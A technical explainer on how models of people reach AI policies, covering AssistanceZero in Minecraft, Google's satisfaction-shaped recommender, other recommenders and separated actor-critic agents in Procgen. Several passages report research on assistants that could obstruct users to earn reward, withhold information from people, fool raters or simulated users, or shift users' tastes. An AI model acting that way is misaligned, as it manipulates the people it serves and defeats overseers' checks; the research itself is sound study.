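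For example, suppose the wall and the roof each lack one block, and the human-action head gives an 80% chance that the user will fill the wall next and a 20% chance that the user will fill the roof. If the assistant also goes for the wall, the pair will place 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 useful blocks on average. If it goes for the roof, they will place 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The search will therefore try the roof more often. If 80 of the 100 simulations begin with the roof and 20 with the wall, the policy head learns to choose the roof with probability 80^1.5 / (80^1.5 + 20^1.5), or 0.89. If the human-action head had given the roof the 80% chance instead, the figures would swap and the policy head would learn to choose the roof with probability 0.11.

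No gradient passes from the human-action head to the policy in this calculation, so a stop-gradient in front of that head would not keep its predictions from influencing the policy. At most, it would make the predictions worse, and they would still reach the policy through the search. The search also chooses the assistant's moves during training, so the predictions affect which situations the policy learns from.

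### The result with search switched off

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from reward without planning. They tested each assistant with a simulated user over 1,000 episodes, using houses that had not appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
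| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search at test time | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because its reward was too noisy. Before the assistant has inferred the goal, it places most blocks wrongly, so PPO trained it to build almost nothing.

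The last row matters most here because, with search off, the policy head chooses every action by itself and the human-action head's output goes unused. The assistant would build just as well if someone deleted the human-action head before release. The policy head has already learned from what the search found with the help of that head's predictions. PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, the download page for the code, suggests running the assistant this way on computers without a graphics processor.

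This pattern is common in systems that learn from search. *AssistanceZero*'s result agrees with *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), which studied MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero, and found that search helped mostly by supplying training targets and better data. In most environments, search added little at test time.

But it's unclear from the result whether the shared features or the search mattered more. Predicting the user's actions may even have contributed little, because the search also relied on the goal and value heads.

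### Looking for an ablation that separates the routes

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. An experimenter could isolate the search route by moving the human-action head into a separate network and letting the search keep using its predictions. The experimenter could isolate the shared features by keeping the head and its loss but having the search assume that the user does nothing. That assumption is practical because one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated users already plans as though its partner will do nothing. If both altered assistants built as much as the original, a third run with neither route would show whether the predictions mattered.

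Laidlaw and colleagues published two ablations of AssistanceZero, and neither removes the human-action head. Removing the memory layers cut the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to about zero, and removing the goal-stability term cut it to 18.1%. They also added a goal head to PPO, which has shared layers but no search, and this lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8% in the best version of PPO. So adding a prediction loss on shared layers did not by itself improve the assistant, at least when the loss was for predicting goals and the algorithm already performed poorly.

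In *BRExIt*, Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) ran a closer test in the board game Connect4. They started from an algorithm that trains a policy to copy a search, as AlphaZero does, and added a head that predicts the opponent's moves. In one version, the head only shaped the features it shared with the policy. In another, the search also used the head's predictions. Each version trained 10 times against each of three opponent programs, for 48 hours per run.

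The prediction head made the policy worse when it only shaped features. A run without the head had an 80% chance of ending up stronger than a run with it. When the search also used the head's predictions, the policy had about a 90% chance of beating the original algorithm, and every such run ended up stronger than every run in which the head only shaped features.

This is the best available evidence that search can be the more powerful route. However, Hernandez and colleagues did not test a version that used predictions in the search without sharing features, so the search may have needed the shared features too. They also measured winning, and a head can put information about an opponent into the policy's features without helping the policy win.

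In Go, however, predicting the opponent sped up training. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained a Go program called KataGo to predict the opponent's next reply as well as choose its own moves. KataGo never used the prediction to choose a move, but training without it took about 1.3 times as long to reach the same strength. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their head predicted the opponent's move in the current position, while Wu's predicted the reply on the next turn. Another difference is that KataGo played against itself, so learning to predict its opponent also gave it practice at choosing good moves. Predicting a person who plays differently would not provide that practice.

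### Choosing whom to practise with

The assistant's knowledge of people can only be as good as the simulated user it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated users. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward. Three imitated recordings of five people building over a total of 18 sessions, nine of them with a human assistant. The other three used piKL, a method that combines imitation with a search for reward.

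The reward-maximising users were too good at building. One trained with AlphaZero finished 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. These users also predicted people's actions poorly. When people built alone, the users' cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actions people took, was at least 6.85. The best imitator scored 1.89, but its small errors added up and it was slow, finishing 71% in 20 minutes, while people finished 95%. The best piKL user scored 1.98 and finished 91% in the same time.

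Assistants trained with piKL users worked best across the whole set of simulated users, and those trained with reward-maximisers worked worst. The model of people built into the simulated user therefore affects the assistant's policy through the training data, and would do so even if the assistant had no human-action head.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 real players. Each player built the same house several times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with a human expert. Players rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

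In one recording that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps break the rest. Here the assistant is using information about the player, who presumably welcomes the help. The study did not measure whether the assistant changed how people wanted to build.

### The case for letting the policy know

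Laidlaw and colleagues designed the search so that predictions about the user would shape the assistant's actions, because an assistant that doesn't anticipate its user can't divide up the work. They support this with a test in which AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and assistants trained by imitation built less than 3%.

They also argue that the design is safer than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings. With RLHF, an assistant can earn reward by fooling the person who rates it. In an assistance game the reward depends on the true goal, so misleading the user into believing the roof is finished changes neither the number of correct blocks nor the reward. The assistant's uncertainty about the goal gives it a further reason to attend to the user, and to ask questions where it can.

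Separating the human model from the policy would be hard in any case, because inferring a goal depends on a model of behaviour. After each user action, the assistant's belief in a goal θ should change in proportion to π_H(a^H | s, θ), the probability that a user with that goal would act that way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the whole human policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Suppose stone and wooden houses are equally likely and the user places a stone block. The belief in a stone house rises to 90% if the model assumes that users pick the right material nine times in ten, but only to 60% if it assumes six times in ten. Some of the human model's assumptions about error therefore reach the policy even if its only input is the inferred goal.

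The safety argument depends on the assistant and user sharing a reward. To get PPO to build at all, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded some versions only for the assistant's own actions, including the version that reached 7.2%. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself. If ten blocks remain and the user places six of them, a shared reward still gives the assistant 10, but a reward for its own actions gives it only 4. Under the second reward, the assistant could gain up to 6 by getting in the user's way, and accurately predicting the user's next move would make that easier. The PPO assistants built so little that the experiments hardly tested this danger. As with LILI's reward horizon, what the reward counts determines whether the policy gains from using its human model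 against the person.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an optimal assistant that shares a person's goal may hide information from them. One reason they identify is human error. In their example, a person must choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the person a summary that identifies the better setting, or a full manual that also shows how much better it is.

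The person follows a standard model of error called Boltzmann rationality, in which mistakes are more common when the options look similar in value. With the summary, the better setting looks worth 4, so the person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4)), or 98%, and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person often picks the worse setting when the difference is only 1, and gets 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore withholds the manual, using a model of the person's mistakes to control what the person sees, though for the person's benefit.

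In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the assistant makes two similar computers look like different kinds to find out which kind the person prefers. It has no reason to do this if the person can simply tell it. Emmons and colleagues call all this interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. But it is hard to know the policy when it is a trained network. Withholding the manual also achieves nothing if the assistant's error model is wrong and the person would have read the manual correctly.

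A trained assistant is also not necessarily optimal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says that AssistanceZero performed well in experiments, but that learning to play assistance games provably optimally was still an open problem. A proof about the incentives of optimal assistants can therefore suggest, but not establish, what a particular network has learned.

### From blocks to conversation

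Laidlaw and colleagues proposed applying the same design to language models. Messages would replace building actions, one language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judge would see the task, an assistant that fooled the simulated user into thinking the task was done would still get a low reward.

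Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that existing solvers for assistance games could not handle goals and actions expressed in natural language. Their system, REVOIR, plans during the conversation. It lists guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR involves no training, so it has neither a prediction loss nor search targets for a policy to copy, but the simulated user still influences every action through the forward route.

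Others have trained language models with simulated users, and the realism of the simulation matters, as it did in Minecraft. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), training with a simulator consistently matched or beat training on single replies to real conversations only when the simulator was sufficiently human-like. The comparison somewhat favoured the single-reply method because the test used the same format.

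*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tried two sources of reward for such training: a separate judge and the simulated user itself. All the trained assistants did better than the original model on a checklist of what a good answer should contain. But when the simulated user supplies the reward, the human model directly determines what the policy learns to do, and an assistant that fools the simulated user is rewarded for it. This setup lacks the protection that Laidlaw and colleagues expected from a separate judge.

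## A Google recommender that blocks gradients from its satisfaction model

In AssistanceZero, errors in predicting the user changed the features that the policy used. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu et al., 2021) describes a Google system that prevents this with a stop-gradient. The system recommends items on a large commercial platform, so its human model predicts real people rather than scripted partners.

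### Filling in the missing surveys

Most recommenders learn from engagement, such as clicks and viewing time. This data is plentiful, but people may spend an hour on something and regret it, so the platform also asks users to rate a recently viewed item from one to five stars. Christakopoulou and colleagues analysed more than two million rated views and found that people who had finished the same share of an item often differed widely in satisfaction.

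Users answer only about 2% of the surveys, and only one in thousands of engagement signals comes with a rating. A reward based on ratings alone would be missing for almost every item a user views. The researchers therefore trained a model to predict whether each person was satisfied with each item they viewed, including the items they never rated. This predictor is a human model, and its output goes into the policy's reward.

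### One user state for two heads

The encoder starts with a recurrent network, which takes in a person's past items in order and updates a running summary after each one. Further layers combine the summary with context, such as the time of day and the type of device. The result is the user state, a list of numbers written u_s. The system also learns a list of numbers, v_a, for each item a. The policy head picks item a with probability

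π(a | s) = exp(u_s · v_a / T) / Σ exp(u_s · v_a′ / T),

where the sum runs over all available items a′. The product u_s · v_a is large when the item suits the user state, and the constant T sets how strongly the policy favours the best matches.

The satisfaction head takes the same u_s and v_a, joins them end to end and passes them through a few layers of its own. Its output, p, is the probability that the person would give four or five stars. It trains only on rated items, with the logistic loss

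−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 for a rating of four or five and 0 for a lower one. If the head outputs 0.9 and the person gives five stars, the loss is 0.11. If the person gives two stars, the loss is 2.30.

The stop-gradient sits between the shared features and the satisfaction head, so training the head changes only its own layers. Christakopoulou and colleagues write that this keeps the head from influencing the policy's parameters. They probably wanted this because survey answers are rare and come mostly from satisfied users, which makes them a poor basis for training features that every recommendation depends on. They could have trained a separate network to predict satisfaction, but they expected the head to benefit from features learned on the much larger engagement data.

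### The prediction becomes part of the reward

The policy learns with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. For each recommendation in the log, the update adds a term

(π(a_t | s_t) / β(a_t | s_t)) · R̃_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

The log comes from earlier versions of the recommender, and β is the probability they gave to the item. The fraction corrects for the difference between their choices and those of the current policy. R̃_t is the reward, which multiplies two parts:

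R̃_t = (engagement reward) × (satisfaction reward).

The engagement part of the reward comes from what the person did. The satisfaction part equals p if p is above 0.75 and zero otherwise. When it is zero, the view adds no reward, however long it lasted.

Suppose a viewer would spend 10 minutes on video A and 8 minutes on video B, p is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and the policy picks each video half the time. If we ignore later views, the slope of the expected reward with respect to A's score is ½ × ½ × (reward for A − reward for B).

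| Reward | Video A | Video B | Slope for A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | 10 | 8 | +0.5 |
| Engagement × p | 6 | 7.2 | −0.3 |
| Engagement × p, with the 0.75 threshold | 0 | 7.2 | −1.8 |

Training on engagement alone makes the policy pick A more often. When the reward includes predicted satisfaction, training favours B, and the threshold makes the push towards B six times as strong.

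A's score is u_s · v_A / T, so the policy loss's gradient also flows back into the user state and the encoder behind it. The satisfaction head's predictions can therefore change the shared features, even though its errors cannot, because the predictions set the size and direction of the policy's update. A stop-gradient could close this path only by keeping the policy loss from training the encoder at all, and the policy head would still learn from the reward.

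Christakopoulou and colleagues clearly intended the satisfaction predictions to affect the policy. They start training with engagement as the only reward and add predicted satisfaction once the satisfaction head is properly trained. They explain that a poorly estimated head could corrupt the policy, since an untrained one would add arbitrary numbers to the reward. They wanted the policy to learn from the human model's predictions but not from its early mistakes. The design is sensible for that purpose, but it would be wrong for someone who also wanted to keep the predictions from influencing the policy.

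### What the user state already contained

Christakopoulou and colleagues also tested which inputs the satisfaction head needed. They scored each version by AUC, which measures how often it ranked a satisfying view above an unsatisfying one. The head did as well with the user state alone as with all the item features together (the item's identity, its creator and how long the person had spent on it). It did better with both than with either alone.

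In this test the satisfaction head works as a probe. If the stop-gradient was on, as in the architecture the researchers describe, the head cannot have put the satisfaction information into the user state, so training the policy must have done so. The information may have come from engagement alone, since viewing habits probably hint at how pleased people are, and in that case it isn't strictly a leak. It may also have come through the satisfaction reward, if that was already switched on. Either way, the information was available to the policy head, which takes the whole user state as input.

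The head may have partly learned people's rating habits. It can predict the ratings of someone who gives everything five stars without any information about the item. If the head predicts that a person will be dissatisfied with nearly everything, most of that person's views would fall below the threshold and get zero reward, so the policy would learn less from the people who are hardest to please. Christakopoulou and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

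### A month of live traffic

On the platform, several candidate generators nominate items, and a ranking model then picks the final list of recommendations. Christakopoulou and colleagues changed one generator. For over a month, they tested it on randomly assigned users against a version rewarded only for engagement.

Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, both statistically significant changes. Both figures depend on another model of people, separate from the satisfaction head, that estimates how they would have rated what they viewed. Other measures came directly from users. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, while ratings of one or two stars fell by 1.89%. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals of recommended items fell by 3.03%. The satisfaction head was not trained on these last three measures, so the changes in them are good evidence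 that the new version suited people better.

The new generator also nominated more items with high estimated satisfaction, so the human model changed the policy's actions. The tested design included the stop-gradient, so this change must have come through the reward. The data may have amplified it, since the system kept training on interactions less than a day old.

A second comparison supports this. Multiplying engagement by p without a threshold reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement. With the threshold, satisfied engagement rose significantly. The two versions differed only in how the same kind of prediction entered the reward. This is the clearest evidence so far that a policy can still learn from a human model even when a stop-gradient works as intended.

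The test shows that the recommender uses the information, but not that it influences people, because nobody measured whether users' tastes changed. The reward could still encourage influence. REINFORCE normally credits a recommendation with some of the reward that comes later, so a policy could gain by making people easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues removed a similar incentive by rewarding their recommender according to a model of what users would have clicked before any influence. Google's satisfaction head lacks this protection because it keeps learning from people who have already seen the system's recommendations.

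### Did the unhappy surveys damage the policy?

Because most ratings are high, a satisfaction head can score well by predicting that everyone is happy. To counter this, Christakopoulou and colleagues gave ratings of one to three stars extra weight in the loss. A weight of 3 or 5 gave the best AUC. In a figure caption, they warn that too large a weight can make satisfaction predictions less accurate and have "a negative effect on the policy head's accuracy".

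The second effect is surprising, since the stop-gradient should keep the survey loss's gradients from reaching the policy. The researchers do not say whether the stop-gradient was on in this experiment, or how the harm came about. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, repeats the warning without explaining it.

If the stop-gradient was off, the explanation is simple: the heavily weighted surveys distorted the shared features. But the reward could also have done the damage with the stop-gradient on. When unsatisfied ratings carry a weight of k, a head that fits its training data perfectly outputs

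p / (p + k(1 − p))

instead of the true probability p. For an item that satisfies nine people in ten, a weight of 3 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.75, and a weight of 5 lowers it to 0.64. Neither clears the threshold, so the policy would earn nothing for recommending a very popular item. Christakopoulou and colleagues rescale the predictions afterwards to correct for the weighting, which should prevent most of this, but the correction may work less well when the weight is extreme.

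Another possible cause is a cap on the total size of the gradient across all weights, which many training programs use. With such a cap, a very large satisfaction loss could shrink the policy's updates even if no gradient from that loss reached the shared features. The paper does not mention a cap, so this is a guess.

Two extra runs, one with the stop-gradient and one without, would help settle the matter. Both would use engagement as the only reward and weight unhappy surveys heavily. If the policy got worse only in the run without the stop-gradient, the gradient route would be the cause. Without such a test, the caption is not evidence that the stop-gradient failed.

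*Lightweight Ranking Heads* (2026) reports a direct test of stop-gradients in a different production recommender. Engineers attach small heads to a large ranking model to try out new prediction tasks quickly, and stop-gradients keep these heads from changing the shared layers. Removing the stop-gradients made the model's main heads less accurate. Some of the small heads also got worse, apparently because the shared layers had learned slightly poorer features. So even small added heads can affect a large recommender through their gradients, and a stop-gradient can prevent this. However, all of these heads make predictions, so the test did not include a policy trained on reward.

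### Letting response prediction train the features

*User Response Models to Improve a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2021) doesn't block these gradients. Three of its four authors also worked on the satisfaction recommender. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Stabilization for Recommender Systems* (Cai, Bao and colleagues, 2023) classifies Chen and colleagues' method as auxiliary training of the state and item features, so the loss for predicting users' responses trains the shared state. Cai and colleagues say the main difference from their own method is that Chen and colleagues' predictions don't replace the reward.

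In Chen and colleagues' Google recommender, errors in predicting people change the policy's features, while in Google's satisfaction recommender, the predictions change the policy's reward. The choice between these designs probably depended on the data, because users respond in some way to most recommendations but rarely answer a survey.

Cai and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, used both routes. Their model predicts how a user will respond to an item, and this prediction replaces the observed reward. The model also shares its user and item features with the policy, but only the prediction loss trains those features. Cai and colleagues put the stop-gradient on the policy's side, the reverse of the satisfaction recommender, because they consider users' immediate responses a steadier training signal than long-term reward.

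They tested the routes on Virtual Taobao, a simulator of online shoppers, and counted how many thousands of episodes each system needed to reach a set level of purchases. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Type of algorithm | Neither route | Predicted reward only | Prediction loss on shared features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Never | 7.56 | 9.43 | 4.87 |
| Actor-critic | Never | 2.94 | 3.28 | 1.67 |
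| Value-based | Never | 3.30 | 2.07 | 1.62 |

In the first row, the system with neither route is plain REINFORCE, and the one with only the prediction loss is Chen and colleagues' method. With either route alone, the policy reached a level that it never reached without them, and it got there fastest with both. This is close to the ablation missing for AssistanceZero, but it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of each route. The systems that combine both routes also stop the policy loss from training the features, and in the other two rows the basic algorithms differ in further ways. The shoppers are also simulated.

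Much of the benefit from the reward route came from removing noise. Suppose a shopper buys an item three times in ten. The observed reward is 1 on some visits and 0 on others, while a good prediction is 0.3 every time. The average is the same, so the policy could eventually have learned most of what the predictor provides from purchases alone. The satisfaction recommender's reward, by contrast, includes a judgement that engagement data alone would not supply.

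Cai and colleagues also ran a two-week live test of coupon recommendations with more than 10 million people. With their system, users returned to the coupon page 3.16% more often and made 0.89% more payments than with a method that considered only their immediate response. The two methods differed in planning horizon as well as training method, so the test cannot separate the two routes.

Language models make it easy to combine the routes. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Recommender Systems with Large Language Models*, Wang, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one language model both to summarise a user's state and to score how well an item suits that user. Both tasks train the same adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The recommender receives the summary as input and the scores as reward during training. After training, it makes recommendations without the language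 model, so the knowledge the language model contributed has to be in the recommender's own weights by then.

### Newer recommenders share more

Companies can save money by sharing encoders, since one model of the user can serve many purposes. *TGR* (2026), a report on an industrial recommender, lists sharing the user encoder across models as one of three design principles. *Unifying Generative Recall and Multi-Objective Ranking in a Single Decoder-Only Sequence* (2026) describes a system in which the same main network selects and ranks candidates.

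Sharing improved predictions at Pinterest, where *UniPinRec* (2026) trained one model both to retrieve items and to predict what users would do with them. The model retrieved items as well as the company's earlier system and predicted user actions better than a model trained on actions alone. A version with frozen item features did worse because the action loss could not adapt them, and a stop-gradient would impose much the same limit. Together with the results for small ranking heads, this suggests that a stop-gradient reduces accuracy when the prediction task is a major one with plenty of data, and helps when the task is a minor addition. Pinterest's model learns from records of user actions rather than from reward, so it is only a stand-in for a policy.

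An advertising system at Tencent, described in *UniVA* (2026), comes closer. Its policy head and value head share one network. The value head estimates the commercial return from showing an ad, which depends partly on how people respond. The value head's loss changes the shared layers, and the system also uses its estimates when ranking ads for users. A stop-gradient would keep the loss from changing the shared layers, but the estimates would still affect the ranking.

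Like Google's system, other recent recommenders try to capture satisfaction that clicks miss. *MTRec* (2025) learns a "mental reward model" of users and adds a loss that aligns the recommender with it. On a short-video platform, this raised average viewing time by about 7%, although viewing time is a doubtful measure of satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a recommender on questionnaire answers. In a seven-day test on 5.1% of a platform's main traffic, this increased viewing time and improved users' questionnaire answers.

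A reward can also steer recommendations without training the policy. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested this on data from the live-streaming platform Kuaishou, applying the reward while the system generates recommendations. Both this method and reinforcement learning, which applies the reward during training, shifted the recommendations towards the company's business objectives, and different guiding rewards led to different behaviour. If a model of people supplied the guiding reward, its predictions would affect what people see even if those predictions had played no part in training the generator.

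## Separate actor and critic networks that still pass information

Giving the predictor and the policy separate networks is a stricter defence than a stop-gradient, because the policy no longer uses the predictor's features. The closest tests of this defence use game-playing agents and involve no people. Each agent has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic stands in for a human model because it is also a learned predictor whose information might reach the policy. The games come from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Researchers often train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on unseen levels.

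### Why prediction can spoil a policy

Researchers split the two networks to improve performance, not safety. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the features a critic needs can make an actor perform worse on new levels.

Their example is a pair of levels from the game Ninja, in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. The two opening screens have the same layout and the same best move, but different backgrounds. A standard agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With a discount factor of 0.999, the first opening is worth 10 × 0.999^24 = 9.76 and the second 10 × 0.999^50 = 9.51. The layout doesn't show how long the level is, so a critic can predict both values only by memorising something like "black background, short level". If the actor shares the critic's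 encoder, it may come to depend on backgrounds too, which won't help it on levels with new backgrounds.

Raileanu and Fergus also trained standard shared-encoder agents on 200 to 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on unseen ones but predicted value less accurately. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because extra levels would make memorising harder and generalising easier whether or not the encoder was shared.

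### Splitting the networks and passing information back

Simply splitting the networks worked poorly at first. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) compared shared and separate networks under PPO, the standard algorithm also used as a baseline for AssistanceZero, and concluded that sharing was critical in Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus note that in the same comparison, the separate version made no progress on many of the games. Their explanation is that reward gives the actor a sparse and noisy signal, while prediction errors give a denser one that builds useful features. The novice in Ndousse and colleagues' grid had a similar problem without its prediction loss.

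Raileanu and Fergus therefore kept the critic in its own network but gave the actor's network a second head, which predicts the advantage of an action. The advantage is how much better things go after the action than the critic expected. It is built from one-step surprises,

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where V is the critic's prediction. In the Ninja example, the two openings differ in value by 0.25. If the agent moves one step closer to the goal, as expected, δ is 0 in both levels. If it wastes a step, δ is about −0.01 in both. The advantage thus gives the actor a measure of which moves are good while leaving out most of the information about the level's length.

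This method, called DAAC, scored 162 on unseen levels, on a scale where PPO scores 100. In tests on four games, it beat a version whose extra head predicted value instead of advantage, and another that kept the advantage head but used a single shared network. Adding a loss to keep the order of two screens from being predictable from the actor's features raised the score only to 164. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses DAAC for an agent that has to generalise to new problems.

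Phasic policy gradient (PPG), the method that Cobbe and colleagues proposed, passes back more. It alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the actor and critic train in separate networks, so errors in predicting value don't change the actor's features.
2. After 32 rounds of this, an auxiliary phase trains a value head on the actor's network to predict the same targets as the critic. The loss is ½(predicted value − target)² plus a penalty for changing the actor's action probabilities.

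The extra value head serves only to bring value information into the actor's features, while the penalty keeps the actor's behaviour roughly the same. Later policy phases can then use that information. PPG learned faster than PPO in nearly every Procgen game, and Cobbe and colleagues think the improved features contributed more to this than the more accurate critic.

"Phasic Policy Gradient" also describes a version with one shared network. A stop-gradient keeps the value loss from updating the shared layers during the policy phase, and it is removed during the auxiliary phase. This version performed almost as well as two separate networks. The result suggests that designers who want to keep information out of a policy may achieve very little by blocking the gradient only most of the time.

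Other methods also separate the networks and then copy information between them. *DNA* (2022) trains the two networks separately, then transfers knowledge from the value network to the policy network in a third phase. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Moon, Lee and Song, 2022) introduces DCPG, a close variant of PPG.

The reason PPG works is disputed. Researchers had credited its success to copying value information rarely and training the critic on each batch of data many times. In *PPG Reloaded*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found across all 16 games that neither was necessary. Frequent copying worked just as well, as long as the penalty on changing the policy stayed strong and the data stayed varied.

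### What the separated networks learned

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the features of each network contained. They trained PPO, PPG and DCPG agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, some with shared encoders and some with separate ones. They then sampled 4,096 moments of play from each trained agent and estimated the mutual information between the features (Z) and other quantities, such as the identity of the level (L) and the reward still to come (V).

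The separate version of PPO matters most here because its actor and critic share no weights and nothing copies value information into the actor. The table compares the information in each network's features with that in a shared encoder.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward (value) | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
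| Whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

An imaginary assembly line helps explain most of this pattern. An agent inspects parts one by one and accepts or rejects each. To act well, it only needs to know whether the current part is defective, which is little help in predicting the next part. To predict its future reward, it needs to know how many parts are left, which helps a lot in predicting the next moment and in identifying the production run (or level). Garcin and colleagues conclude that one encoder usually can't be ideal for both acting and predicting reward.

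Separation helped performance too, and the separate model beat a shared one with four times as many weights. The fall in level information is also the benefit that Raileanu and Fergus had hoped for. Garcin and colleagues prove that the gap between an agent's average return on its n training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² · I(Z;L) / n),

where D is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards and Z is the actor's features. A 20% fall in I(Z;L) lowers this ceiling by about 11%, since √0.8 is 0.89, although the actual gap may already have been well below the ceiling.

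The shared network trained on each batch three times, whereas the separate actor trained once and the separate critic nine times, so some of the drop in memorised level information could come from training the actor less. The different schedule might also explain why separation worked here after failing for Cobbe and colleagues, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The 37% rise in value information is harder to explain, because the actor had no value head and its loss did not include value prediction. An actor can encode less about the level and more about value, because some features predict value in every level. For example, a goal that is visible on the screen usually means that reward is close.

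### Better extraction or richer data

The only remaining link between the two networks was the advantage, which Garcin and colleagues computed from the critic's predictions and used to train the actor. They considered two ways this link could have increased the actor's information about value.

The first is the data the actor collects. The advantage affects which actions the actor learns to take, and those actions determine which screens it sees. For example, a game might have two routes to the goal, only one of which shows how far away the goal is. If the critic's predictions make that route look slightly better, the actor will take it more often. It will then see screens with more information about future reward, and its features will contain more of that information even if the encoder gets no better at finding it.

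The second way information can pass between the networks is implicit teaching. Both encoders receive the same screens, and the gradients from the advantage might train the actor's encoder to pick out the same information as the critic's.

Garcin and colleagues separated these explanations by dividing the value information in the actor's features by the value information in the screens. As a made-up example, suppose the screens contain 2 bits of information about value and the actor extracts half of it, or 1 bit. If the actor's new behaviour produces screens with 2.74 bits and the actor still extracts half, it gets 1.37 bits, a rise of 37%. If the screens had stayed at 2 bits, the actor would have needed to extract 68.5% to reach the same total.

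The actual fractions were much higher than half. The actor's features contained 89.3% of the available value information with a shared encoder and 90.1% with separate ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The screens contained more value information after the split. These results favour the first explanation.

A finding of no significant difference can simply mean that the test was too imprecise, and the margins here were a few percentage points. But the high starting point makes the conclusion firmer, because an actor that already extracts 89.3% of what is available can gain at most another 12% by extracting the rest. Unless the estimates are badly off, most of the 37% gain had to come from the data.

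Level identity changed in the opposite way. The policy doesn't choose which level it plays, so the screens contained about as much information about the level as before, but the fraction that the actor extracted fell from 65.2% to 52.3%. This relative drop of about 20% matches the table. Separation therefore made the actor's encoder keep less of the information that identifies a level, but it had no such effect on information about value.

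Experiments by Garcin and colleagues suggest that the critic influences what information the agent's screens contain, and that better play doesn't fully explain this effect. They changed only the critic's training. When they added an objective called MICo, which makes features reflect differences in value, the screens contained more value information in most cases. In PPO this change made the agent play worse, so better play can't explain the increase. When they instead trained the critic to predict how the game unfolds, the screens contained more information about which actions the agent had taken.

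In the MICo experiment, the fraction of level information that the separate PPO actor extracted rose from 52.3% to 60.4% when MICo was applied to the critic, with a standard error of about 3 points on each figure. The screens identify the level about equally well in either case, so the actor's encoder seems to have become better at extracting that information. This could be implicit teaching, or the actor could have learned different features because it trained on different screens. The fraction of value information didn't change significantly, so the case against implicit teaching is good for value information but weaker for other kinds.

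PPG can't help settle this, because it copies value information on purpose. It does show a side effect of copying, since its separate actor extracted 75.5% of the available level information, compared with 52.3% for PPO's. Garcin and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the extra training steps. They attribute PPG's better performance to value information that holds across levels, which PPG learns from large and varied batches.

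### Later evidence on the critic's influence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Garcin and colleagues' test, but two later papers bear on it.

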